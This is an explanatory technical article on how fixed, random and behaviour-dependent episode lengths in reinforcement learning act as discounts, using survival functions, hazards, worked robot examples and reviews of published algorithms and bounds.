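# Episode-length distributions in reinforcement learning and the time preferences they teach agents

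## What are episode lengths, stopping risks and time preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number as reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Training usually runs in episodes. In each episode, the agent acts for a number of steps before a reset returns it to a starting position. A designer can fix the length of an episode, draw it at random each time, or change it as training goes on. This choice affects how much late reward counts, because the agent never collects reward that would have come after the reset.

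### Agent, policy, return and value

Suppose a robot earns one point for every metre it walks before a reset. At each step it observes its state, such as its posture and speed, and takes an action, which is a set of torques on its motors. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training changes that rule. If the robot walks one metre per step and is reset after ten steps, the episode length, H, is 10 and the robot earns 10 points.

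The return from step h is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with a possible markdown for delay:

G(h) = R(h) + γR(h+1) + γ²R(h+2) + … + γ^(H−h) R(H)

Here R(h) is the reward at step h, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the metre the robot walks at step 5 adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return from step 1. With γ = 1, it adds a full point. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) explain that a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever. A fixed episode length already keeps it finite, but many practitioners discount anyway to favour early reward.

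A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. If a robot never falls, γ = 1 and the episode lasts ten steps, the value at step 7 is 4, because the robot will still walk at steps 7, 8, 9 and 10. At step 10, the value is 1, even if the robot is in the same posture.

Researchers have long trained a simulated robot of nearly this kind. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a one-legged robot in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training tasks. The hopper earns a point for each step it stays upright, plus a reward proportional to its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends early if its torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time at the default settings.

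The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the policy, one token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and one response as an episode. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for instance for a correct answer. For a model that works through many turns with tools, the corresponding limit is an interaction budget, a maximum number of turns or tokens. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. Any time preference that a model acquires from training with γ = 1 must therefore come from something other than the discount factor, and the rule that ends the episode is an obvious candidate.

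### Why designers limit episodes

An agent early in training often gets stuck. A robot that has walked into a corner can push against the wall for thousands of steps, which use computing time and teach it very little. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares cutting off the episode to picking the robot up and moving it somewhere it can learn. Resets also expose the agent to more varied situations, which is why Pardo and colleagues stopped training episodes after 50 steps in a task with no natural end. In that task, a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, and 50 steps were usually enough to reach one target.

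Researchers need a cutoff to score agents on tasks that have no natural end. *dm_control* (2020) describes a suite of simulated control tasks, nearly all of which give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and could run indefinitely. Each episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so scores on different tasks share a scale from 0 to 1,000 and researchers can average them.

But the cutoff can distort those scores. Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The original version had no early cutoff, and agents needed a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. A later version stopped every episode at 200 steps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for a single algorithm. The short cutoffs made its average performance look better and the differences between runs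 look smaller, because they limited how long a disastrous episode could last. The paper recommends setting the cutoff high, but below the total number of learning steps.

Designers can also end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. This speeds up training by removing steps where the agent's actions no longer matter. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warns that the ending rule also reveals information about the reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, a program that has to infer the reward only has to work out whether it is positive or negative. The documentation therefore recommends fixed-length episodes for evaluating such programs.

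### Fixed, random and scheduled lengths

According to *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023), most theoretical work assumes a fixed episode length that the agent knows in advance. The paper studies episodes whose length is drawn at random at the start, where the agent doesn't learn the length until the episode stops. For example, an online platform cannot tell when a particular user will leave, but the distribution of visit lengths is predictable.

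With fixed lengths, every episode stops after the same number of steps. With uniform lengths, every whole number of steps up to some maximum is equally likely. With geometric lengths, the episode has the same probability p of ending after each step. With heavy-tailed lengths, some episodes are so long that the share still running falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Mandal and colleagues remark that such lengths often appear in practice. A length curriculum changes the limit during training, usually by raising it. ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe for shortening the reasoning of language models, lowers the limit instead. A response longer than the cutoff receives no reward, and the cutoff tightens from one round of training to the next.

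These rules set the length regardless of what the agent does, but in many tasks the agent's own behaviour ends the episode. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports an evaluation in mazes where an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses three times as many actions as a perfect solution needs, or goes 30 steps without changing anything. The 30-step rule ended 139 of 150 episodes, so the action limit ended at most 11. When agents can end episodes themselves, the distribution of lengths depends partly on the policy, and the designer's chosen limit describes only part of the stopping risk.

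### The survival function and the hazard

Two functions describe any random episode length H. The survival function, S(h), is the probability that an episode reaches step h, or P(H ≥ h). The hazard, λ(h), is the probability that the episode ends after step h, given that it reaches step h, or P(H = h | H ≥ h).

The order of events within a step matters for both. The agent acts at step h, receives its reward, and only then does the episode end or go on. Every episode therefore includes step 1, and S(1) = 1. Suppose that, out of 100 episodes, 20 end after step 1, another 20 after step 2, and the remaining 60 after step 3:

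| Step h | Episodes that reach it | S(h) | Episodes that end after it | Hazard λ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.00 |

As many episodes end after step 2 as after step 1, but the hazard is higher at step 2 because fewer episodes remain. The hazard λ and the survival function S determine each other. An episode reaches step 3 only if it does not end after step 1 or step 2, so S(3) = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. In general, S(h) is the product of 1 − λ(j) over all steps j before h.

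Both ideas come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death, a relapse or a mechanical failure. *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the discrete-time version, notes that the hazard is a probability in discrete time but a rate in continuous time. Statisticians often index the survival function differently by one step. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, for example, defines it as the probability of lasting beyond a step, which would move the 0.80 at step 2 in the table to step 1.

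### Termination and truncation

An episode can stop because the task is over or because someone has interrupted it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* page calls the first termination and the second truncation. A walking robot's episode terminates if the robot falls and cannot get up. An engineer who needs the simulator for another run truncates the episode by stopping the robot while it is still walking well and could collect more reward.

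A time limit can count as either a termination or a truncation. In a one-minute race, the clock is part of the task, so the end of the minute is a termination. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* adds that in such a task the agent's observations should include the time remaining, since the same posture has a different value with fifty seconds left than with one. A learning program has to value the future at zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should add an estimate of what the agent would still have earned.

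### Why a known end matters

Suppose that the robot can also lunge. A lunge covers three metres in one step instead of one, but the robot then needs five steps to get up, during which it earns no reward. In the middle of a long episode, a lunge gains two metres over an ordinary step but loses the five metres the robot would have walked while getting up. On the last step, it gains two metres and loses none, because the episode resets before the robot has to get up. The return excludes losses that would come after the episode ends, and behaviour that increases the return only for this reason is called end-of-episode exploitation.

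Pardo and colleagues reduce the problem to two states. The agent starts in the first, where it can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state and loses 1 point at every later step. In an episode of ten steps, an agent that jumps at once ends with 1 − 9 = −8 points. An agent that waits until the tenth step to jump ends with 1 point, and jumping any earlier leaves it with 0 or less.

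To do this, the agent must know when it has reached the last step. Under a fixed limit, it can count steps from the start if it has a way to keep count. Under a random length, it can know at most the hazard, and a robot that lunges on a guess may well lose reward by falling.

### Two meanings of time preference

Time preference is how an agent trades earlier reward against later reward. The term does not imply that the agent has feelings. It has two meanings in discussions of training, so a claim such as "short episodes teach impatience" can be true under one meaning and false under the other.

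The first is the preference built into the training objective. Anyone who knows the discount factor and the distribution of episode lengths can work it out before training starts. For instance, if γ is 1 and half of all episodes reach step 20, a metre at step 20 adds half as much to the expected return as a metre at step 1. The second is the disposition of the trained agent, which can be learned only by observing its choices, such as whether the robot gives up a metre now for two metres later and whether it lunges near the end of an episode.

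The two can differ because of what the agent observes. In the two-state problem, an agent that sees the remaining time can learn to jump at the last moment. An agent that does not see it does best by staying put, even though it has the same objective.

A short episode does not by itself produce an agent that disregards everything beyond it, because the learning rule also matters. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, with a rule that treated each cutoff as an interruption, and the resulting agent could hop for at least a million steps. In their time-limited experiments, by contrast, an agent that could observe the time dived forward just before the limit.

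A task may have more than one version of its objective. The stated goal of the tasks in *dm_control* is to maximise average reward over an unlimited future, but its designers' agents maximise a discounted sum, and the published scores cover 1,000 steps. The first two objectives lead to the same policies as the discount factor γ approaches 1, but they may lead to different policies at the values people use.

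A fair test of disposition puts differently trained agents into the same situation. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) did this with simulated robots. One set of agents learned to maximise reward only up to the next reset, while the other learned on continuing tasks, where reward after a reset also counted. The experimenters then ran both sets on the continuing tasks for 10,000 steps. In most cases, the agents trained on continuing tasks earned reward at a higher rate but also caused more resets. A likely reason is that, for the first set, a fall means losing all the reward that would have followed, while for the second it means only a short interruption. When the experimenters penalised resets heavily, most agents caused fewer of them and usually earned reward at about the same rate as before.

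## How does a random episode length act as a discount on later reward?

An agent can collect the reward at step 50 only in episodes that last at least 50 steps. If episode lengths are random, later rewards therefore add less to the expected total, even when the discount factor γ is 1. The size of this reduction depends only on the survival function, provided the agent's behaviour does not affect when the episode ends.

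### From a random length to a discount

The robot again walks one metre per step, and 20% of episodes end after step 1, 20% after step 2 and 60% after step 3. Averaging over the episode lengths gives an expected distance of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4 metres. Adding up the expected distance at each step gives the same result. Every episode includes the first metre, 80% include the second and 60% include the third, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 metres. The numbers 1, 0.8 and 0.6 are the values of S(h).

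The general argument follows the second way. Let R(h) be the reward the agent would get at step h if the episode ran that far, and let I(h) be 1 if the episode reaches step h and 0 if it doesn't. The total reward in an episode is then

I(1)R(1) + I(2)R(2) + I(3)R(3) + …

because every term after the end is zero. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected total is the sum of E[I(h)R(h)] over all steps. If the length is independent of everything else that happens in the episode, each of these splits into E[I(h)] × E[R(h)]. And since I(h) equals 1 with probability S(h), its expectation is S(h). Hence

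E[total reward] = S(1)E[R(1)] + S(2)E[R(2)] + S(3)E[R(3)] + …

The right-hand side is the discounted return in an episode that never ends, where the reward at step h has weight S(h). Mandal and colleagues build their analysis on this identity. They need the weights to have a finite sum, because otherwise the expected total reward could be infinite. Setting every reward to 1 shows that this sum is the mean episode length. The condition holds if S(h) = 1/h^a for any a above 1, but fails if S(h) falls only as fast as 1/h.

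With geometric lengths, an episode reaches step h if it survives h − 1 chances of ending, so S(h) = (1 − p)^(h−1), which is the weight that a discount factor of 1 − p would give to step h. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace this observation to a 1970 textbook by Cyrus Derman and caution that the two problems match only in expectation. For example, with γ = 0.99 and no stopping, the walking robot's discounted return is 100 every time. With γ = 1 and a 1% chance of stopping after each step, its return averages 100 metres but has a standard deviation of about 99.5. The best policy is the same, but the second robot learns from much noisier data.

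### The weight of a reward k steps ahead

If an episode has reached step h, the probability that it will also reach step h + k is P(H ≥ h+k | H ≥ h), which equals S(h+k)/S(h). This ratio is the implied discount on a reward k steps ahead. In the three-step example, a reward one step ahead has a weight of 0.8/1 = 0.80 at step 1 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 at step 2.

The weight stays the same throughout the episode only if lengths are geometric. Suppose the one-step ratio S(h+1)/S(h) is the same number c at every step. Since S(1) = 1, we get S(2) = c, S(3) = c² and, in general, S(h) = c^(h−1), which is the geometric survival function with p = 1 − c. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the continuous-time counterpart, in which only a constant hazard produces a memoryless survival function. Under any other distribution, an agent that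 would give up one metre now for 1.3 metres in the next step may refuse the same trade later in the episode. In the three-step example, it accepts at step 1, where the later reward is worth 1.04 metres, and refuses at step 2, where it is worth 0.975 metres.

An agent with non-exponential discounting can abandon its own plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. It then applies the same weights starting from the next step, which makes exercising worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home instead. Only exponential discounting rules out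 such reversals for every sequence of rewards.

But the reversal comes from restarting the weights, which a random episode length gives no reason to do. Suppose that half of all episodes reach step 2 and a third reach step 3. An agent that has reached step 2 has a (1/3)/(1/2), or two-thirds, chance of reaching step 3. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent sticks to its plan. Dividing by S(h) scales up all the remaining rewards by the same factor, so the agent's ranking of its options stays the same. A non-geometric length makes the agent treat the same offer differently at different times without making it regret a plan it has already made.

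### Why the best action depends on elapsed time

To find the best policy, one works backwards from the end. Let V(h, x) be the most reward that an agent in state x at step h can expect from then on. If r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, and x′ is the state that follows, then

V(h, x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + [S(h+1)/S(h)] × E[V(h+1, x′)] }

Mandal and colleagues derive a recursion of this form. The factor S(h+1)/S(h) is the chance of surviving one more step, or 1 − λ(h).

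The robot that can lunge three metres, and then needs five steps to get up, shows how it works. With the three-step distribution, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Chance of another step | Value of lunging now | Value of walking now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | lunge |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 | walk |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 1 + 0.80 × 3.25 = 3.60 | walk |

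The robot has the same posture in all three rows, but it should walk in two of them and lunge in the third. If episode lengths were geometric, the factor would be 1 − p in every row, and there would be no last row to start from. The number of steps remaining would have the same distribution at every step, so one table of values would be enough for the whole episode, and the best action would depend only on the posture.

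Schultheis and colleagues reach the same result in continuous time, where a varying hazard makes both the value function and the best policy depend on elapsed time. The best action may still be the same at every step. For example, if a robot can choose between one metre and two with no later consequences, it should always take two, whatever the hazard. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when the discount factor varies with time, there is always a best policy that picks a single action for each state at each time, so an agent that knows the state and the time does not need to randomise.

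### Counting the same risk twice

Many designers combine a discount factor below 1 with random stopping, which multiplies the discount factor by the probability that the episode continues. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of ending after each step, a reward one step ahead has a weight of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, which is 1/(1 − γ) in the standard case. It is the number of full-value steps equivalent to the discounted future. A discount factor of 0.99 alone gives a horizon of 100 steps, as does a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Together they give 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50 steps. A reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37 under either one alone and about 0.13 under both.

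Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes two interpretations. In the first, γ expresses how much less a later reward is worth, as an interest rate does, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to interest of (1 − 0.99)/0.99, or about 1.01% per step. In the second, γ accounts for the chance that something outside the agent's control will end the episode. A designer who means the first and also stops episodes at random should multiply the two factors, which gives the correct weight of 0.9801. Under the second interpretation, stopping episodes at random already accounts for the risk, because the agent never receives the rewards that would have come later, so discounting those rewards as well counts the same risk twice.

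To get the intended effective horizon, a designer can first choose the combined factor, which is γ times the chance that the episode continues, and then solve for γ. A horizon of 80 steps requires a combined factor of 1 − 1/80 = 0.9875. If the episode has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, γ should be 0.9875/0.99, or about 0.9975. With that stopping chance, no γ up to 1 can bring the horizon above 100 steps.

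### Learning with random lengths

The backward recursion requires knowing how actions change the state, which a learning agent has to find out by acting. Mandal and colleagues extend UCB-VI, an earlier method for episodes of a fixed and known length. UCB-VI keeps a table of the estimated total reward from each action in each state, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it explores actions that might still turn out to be good.

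When episode length is random, there is no fixed last step from which to plan backwards. Mandal and colleagues therefore choose a planning cutoff beyond which the remaining values of S(h) sum to at most a small number Δ. No reward exceeds 1 in their setting, so ignoring everything after the cutoff lowers expected reward by at most Δ per episode. Treating every episode as average in length would fail when lengths are heavy-tailed. A cutoff that almost no episode exceeds would be far too long with heavy tails or a large number of episodes. The algorithm keeps a separate table for each step up to the cutoff, links them with the factor S(h+1)/S(h), and acts arbitrarily afterwards.

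For T episodes with geometric lengths, the cutoff is log T / log(1/γ), where γ is now the chance of surviving a step. With 100 episodes and γ = 0.95, the cutoff is about 90 steps, although the average episode lasts only 20. If the lengths are heavy-tailed, with S(h) = 1/h², the cutoff grows much faster, as the cube root of T.

The paper measures success by regret, which is the expected reward of a benchmark policy, summed over all T episodes, minus what the learner earns. If regret grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The upper bounds grow with T as follows, leaving out logarithmic terms and the factors for the numbers of states and actions:

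| Episode lengths | Distribution known | Distribution estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| S(h) = 1/h⁴ | T^(4/7) | T^(5/8) |
| S(h) = 1/h² | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |

The last column applies when the learner does not know the distribution. The learner runs the algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the one before. After each block, it calculates the share of that block's episodes that reached each step and uses these shares as S(h) in the next block. For S(h) = 1/h^a, the paper's corollary gives an exponent of (a + 1)/(2a) once T is large enough, while its introduction gives a/(1 + 2a). The introduction's exponent can't be right, because at a = 2 it would be 2/5, lower than the 2/3 for a known distribution, which would mean that a learner does better by not knowing the distribution.

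For geometric lengths, the bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^1.5 and matches the best possible rate for a comparable problem without episodes. However, it holds only when the number of episodes, T, is at least the cube of the number of states, times the number of actions, divided by (1 − γ)⁴. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.95, that is 320 million episodes. For heavy-tailed lengths with a between 1 and 2, the bound has a constant of (a − 1)^(−a/(a−1)). This is about 25 at a = 1.4 and 100 billion at a = 1.1, where the average episode lasts only about 11 steps.

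The experiment is much smaller. Mandal and colleagues tested the algorithm on Taxi, a standard task on a 5 × 5 grid, for 100 episodes, and averaged the results of 10 trials. They compared it with two variants of UCB-VI, each with three assumed lengths, on nine distributions:

- Geometric lengths, with γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975. The new algorithm had lower regret than every baseline at 0.95 and 0.975, but only matched the best one at 0.9.
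- Quasi-hyperbolic lengths, which have one high chance of ending after step 1 and a constant chance after that. In the most extreme case, about a third of episodes end after step 1, and the hazard is 5% from then on. The new algorithm had lower regret in all three cases.
- Heavy-tailed lengths with a = 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, plus an offset of 20 steps. The new algorithm only matched the best baseline in all three cases.

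The offset probably explains the last result. If the experimenters added 20 steps to each draw, between 62% and 75% of episodes lasted exactly 21 steps, so a method that assumes a fixed length of about 20 would be nearly right. The geometric case with γ = 0.95 is more informative. Its average length is 20, but the baselines that assumed 20 steps still did worse, because they gave full weight to every step up to the twentieth and none to later steps. These results come from only ten trials on one small grid, with far fewer episodes than the theorem requires.

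### A benchmark that knows the length

Mandal and colleagues measure regret against two benchmarks. The first is the best policy for the survival-weighted objective, chosen without knowing when the episode will end. The second is the best policy for each episode's length, chosen as if that length were known before the episode starts. They claim in Lemma 1 that a learner's regret against the second benchmark is never greater than its regret against the first. If so, the bounds would also apply to the original problem of uncertain lengths.

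The lemma fails on a task where the agent should act only at the last step. Suppose that half of all episodes last one step and half last two, and that the robot can walk or lunge. A robot that knows the length lunges at the last step. It covers 3 metres in a short episode and 4 in a long one, for an average of 3.5. A robot that doesn't know the length has two sensible options. Lunging at once gives 3 metres whatever the length. Walking first and lunging at step 2, if there is one, gives 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The best it can do is 3 metres. This robot has zero regret against the first benchmark and a regret of half a metre per episode against the second, however long it trains. (Dividing all distances by three brings the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 that the paper assumes and changes nothing else.)

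In general, choosing the best policy separately for each length yields at least as much as choosing one policy for all lengths. The inequality in Lemma 1 is therefore reversed, and it holds only when a single policy is best for every length. The published version states the lemma without a proof. A robot that doesn't know the length also can't make up the difference by guessing a new length at every step. In the lunging task, this robot would guess "one step" half the time and lunge at once. In half of the long episodes, it would still be on the floor at step 2. It averages 2.75 metres, because its history differs from that of a robot that knew the length from the start.

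Guessing the length does work in some other problems. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) studies a prediction game against an adversary. The learner averages its play over all the lengths that are still possible, and if the adversary doesn't know the length either, the learner does as well as when both know it. In that game, the learner's past choices do not change its position, whereas a robot that lunges falls to the floor.

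*Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) gives another example in which an agent can lose reward because it doesn't know the episode length. The agent chooses repeatedly between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and an option whose reward starts near zero and rises by 0.01 each time the agent picks it. The steady option is better over 100 rounds, with a total reward of 100, but the rising option is better over 300 rounds, with a total of about 450. An agent that doesn't know which length applies must still choose between them during the first 100 rounds. If it picks the steady option fewer than 50 times in those rounds, it gets at most about 63 when the game stops at 100. If it picks the steady option 50 or more times, it gets at most about 363 when the game goes on to 300.

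None of this affects the identity between random episode lengths and discounting, because its derivation does not use the lemma. The regret bounds also hold if regret is measured against the first benchmark, which is the fairer comparison for an agent that cannot know the episode length.

### When behaviour affects the ending

The derivation of the identity requires episode length to be independent of the agent's actions. This is true when a timer or a random draw at the start of the episode sets the length. It is much less plausible for Mandal and colleagues' motivating example of visits to an online platform, because users may leave when the platform recommends things they dislike. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) lists users abandoning a recommender system among the cases where the agent's actions influence when the episode ends.

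When an agent's actions affect when the episode ends, each policy has its own survival function. Suppose a careful robot walks one metre per step and has a 1% chance of falling after each step, which ends the episode. A fast robot covers two metres per step and has a 4% chance of falling. With no other limit on episode length, the careful robot lasts 100 steps on average and covers 100 metres, while the fast one lasts 25 steps and covers 50. If a designer measured S(h) on the fast robot and applied it to both as a fixed discount, the careful robot would score 25 and the fast one 50, so the designer would wrongly choose the fast robot. The careful robot looks more patient because it gives up a metre now to gain more later, but its patience comes from its control over the risk of falling.

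Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that, in such cases, the expected return equals the expected number of steps times the average reward per step, taken over all the states the agent visits. For the careful robot this is 100 × 1, and for the fast one 25 × 2. The expected number of steps is also a factor in the policy gradient, the formula that many algorithms use to adjust a policy. This factor changes as the policy improves, but programmers often treat it as a constant and leave it out, since a constant would only change the size of each adjustment. As a result, the size of the adjustments drifts during training.

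The researchers compared the correct and shortened formulas on three tasks where the agent loses about a point per step, or incurs a small time penalty, until it reaches a goal. In a version of Mountain Car, the average episode shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training. The shortened formula leaves out this factor, so its adjustments grew about a hundredfold relative to the correct ones. Learning was slower with the shortened formula on all three tasks, and in a simulation of molecular motion the correct formulas took about half as long. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each formula, which makes the comparison fair, but they used plain gradient ascent. Optimisers that rescale their own adjustments might hide part of the difference. Leaving out the factor changes the size of an adjustment but not its direction, so it affects how fast the agent learns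 without changing which policy is best.

Other methods make the discount depend on the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an outside observer who may interrupt the episode, such as a passenger who takes over from an autonomous car. Each action adds to a running cost, and the chance of an interruption depends on the total. A passenger might tolerate one hard brake but take over after the tenth. The algorithm estimates this chance and uses it to adjust the discount factor during the episode, so the weight on later reward depends on how the agent has acted and not only on elapsed time. The algorithm learned faster than the baselines in driving tasks and in simplified Atari games.

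*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of ending. The discount factor sets a random, geometrically distributed stopping time that the agent cannot influence, while survival depends on the policy. A designer can then require a minimum probability that the agent is still alive at the stopping time. This replaces a separate requirement for every step with a single requirement on an average, which can hide late failures. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always survives for 300 steps and then always fails has a 95% chance of being alive at the stopping time.

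Success can end an episode too. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this case with fixed-length episodes, for tasks that give a reward only for success. If every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. If the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, discounting favours early success. With γ = 0.99, a policy with a 70% chance of succeeding in 10 steps scores 0.63 and one with a 90% chance of succeeding in 60 steps scores 0.49, so the agent learns to prefer the less reliable policy.

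When episode length depends on behaviour, subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can also change how policies rank. When length is independent of behaviour, subtracting 1.5 points per step lowers every policy's expected total by 1.5 times the mean length, so the ranking stays the same. But the same subtraction takes the careful robot from 100 points to −50 and the fast robot from 50 to 12.5, which reverses their ranking. The careful robot now loses half a point at every step, so longer episodes lower its total.

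This mechanism is why the documentation for the imitation library warns that the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the reward. In CartPole, any constant positive reward teaches an agent to keep the pole up, because that prolongs the episode. In Mountain Car, any constant negative reward teaches it to reach the top quickly. An algorithm that happens to favour positive rewards can therefore do well in CartPole without learning anything about the task. The documentation cites an experiment in which GAIL, a method for learning from demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations. The same researchers proposed a correction for the bias towards one sign, but every algorithm can still use the information in the ending rule. By default, the library blocks training of GAIL and two similar methods on tasks with variable episode lengths. It doesn't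 check this for methods that copy an expert's individual actions, since they don't use information about when an episode ends.

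## How does the risk of ending change as an episode goes on?

If an agent cannot affect when an episode ends, the remaining hazards determine how much weight later reward gets. The mean episode length does not show how the hazard changes over time. When episodes average 100 steps, an agent at step 100 may be on its last step, or it may expect another 198 after the current one.

### Four distributions with a mean of 100

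A designer who wants episodes of 100 steps on average could choose any of these rules:

- Fixed: every episode lasts exactly 100 steps.
- Geometric: the episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step.
- Uniform: every whole number of steps from 1 to 199 is equally likely.
- Mixture: each episode draws its own stopping probability p at the start and keeps it to the end. The draw comes from a Beta(2, 99) distribution, which puts about seven draws in eight between 0.5% and 5%.

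*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) defines mixture tasks, in which each episode draws its own hazard at the start. Statisticians call the resulting distribution of lengths beta-geometric and also use it outside machine learning. *Parameter estimation of beta-geometric model with application to human fecundability data* (2014) uses it to model how many months couples take to conceive, assuming that each couple's chance of conceiving stays constant from month to month but varies between couples.

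The hazard for fixed lengths is 0 before step 100 and 1 at step 100. For geometric lengths, it is 0.01 at every step by definition. For uniform lengths, the hazard at step h is 1/(200 − h), because 200 − h of the 199 possible lengths are at least h and one of them equals h.

The mixture takes a little more work. An episode with stopping probability p reaches step h with probability (1 − p)^(h−1). The Beta(2, 99) distribution gives p a density of 9,900 p(1 − p)^98. The survival function is the average of the first expression over the second:

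S(h) = 9,900 ∫ p(1 − p)^(97+h) dp = 9,900 / [(98 + h)(99 + h)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Dividing S(h+1) by S(h) leaves (98 + h)/(100 + h), so the hazard is 2/(100 + h). It starts at about 2% and falls towards zero.

The expected number of steps left, counting the current one, is the sum of S(h+k)/S(h) over k = 0, 1, 2, .... In a uniform episode at step h, the number of steps left is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 200 − h, so it averages (201 − h)/2. For the mixture, each term 1/[(98 + j)(99 + j)] equals 1/(98 + j) − 1/(99 + j), so most of the sum cancels and the expected number is 99 + h.

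| Lengths | Survival function S(h) | Hazard after step h | Expected steps left, counting step h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 1 up to step 100 | 0 until step 100, then 1 | 101 − h |
| Geometric, p = 0.01 | 0.99^(h−1) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Uniform on 1 to 199 | (200 − h)/199 | 1/(200 − h) | (201 − h)/2 |
| Mixture, Beta(2, 99) | 9,900/[(98 + h)(99 + h)] | 2/(100 + h) | 99 + h |

Setting h = 1 in the last column gives 100 in every row, which confirms the means. *Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions* (2020) gives the mean of the mixture as β/(α − 1) for a Beta(α, β) draw with α > 1. The formula gives 99 here instead of 100 because the paper doesn't count the last step. With α = 1, the survival function would fall only as fast as 1/h and the mean would be infinite.

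### The same hazard at step 100

At step 100, halfway through the uniform range, the geometric, uniform and mixture hazards are all 0.01. The three distributions also have the same mean length, so a designer who checked only the mean and the hazard at this step would find no difference between them. But the expected number of steps left is 100 for geometric lengths, 50.5 for uniform ones and 199 for the mixture, because it also depends on the hazards at all later steps.

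The weight on a reward 20 steps ahead, S(h+20)/S(h), shows the same thing:

| Lengths | At step 1 | At step 100 | At step 170 | At step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0 | – | – |
| Geometric | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | – |
| Mixture | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(A dash means no episode lasts that long.) With geometric lengths, the walking robot should give up one metre now only if it gains at least 1.22 metres 20 steps later, whatever the current step. With uniform lengths, this minimum rises from 1.11 metres at step 1 to 3 metres at step 170. With the mixture, it falls from 1.44 metres at step 1 to 1.07 metres at step 500. The robot in the mixture would therefore look like the least patient of the four over the first few steps, but more patient than the robot with geometric lengths from step 200 onwards.

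At step 100, a reward 20 steps ahead has nearly the same weight under all three random distributions, between 0.80 and 0.83. But a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.37 with geometric lengths, 0.44 with the mixture and 0 with uniform lengths, because no episode in the uniform case reaches step 200.

The difference would also be visible in records of episode lengths. About 31% of mixture episodes end within 20 steps, compared with 18% of geometric episodes and 10% of uniform ones. The median length is 42 steps for the mixture, 69 for the geometric distribution and 100 for the uniform. But about one mixture episode in 122 reaches step 1,000, compared with one geometric episode in 23,000.

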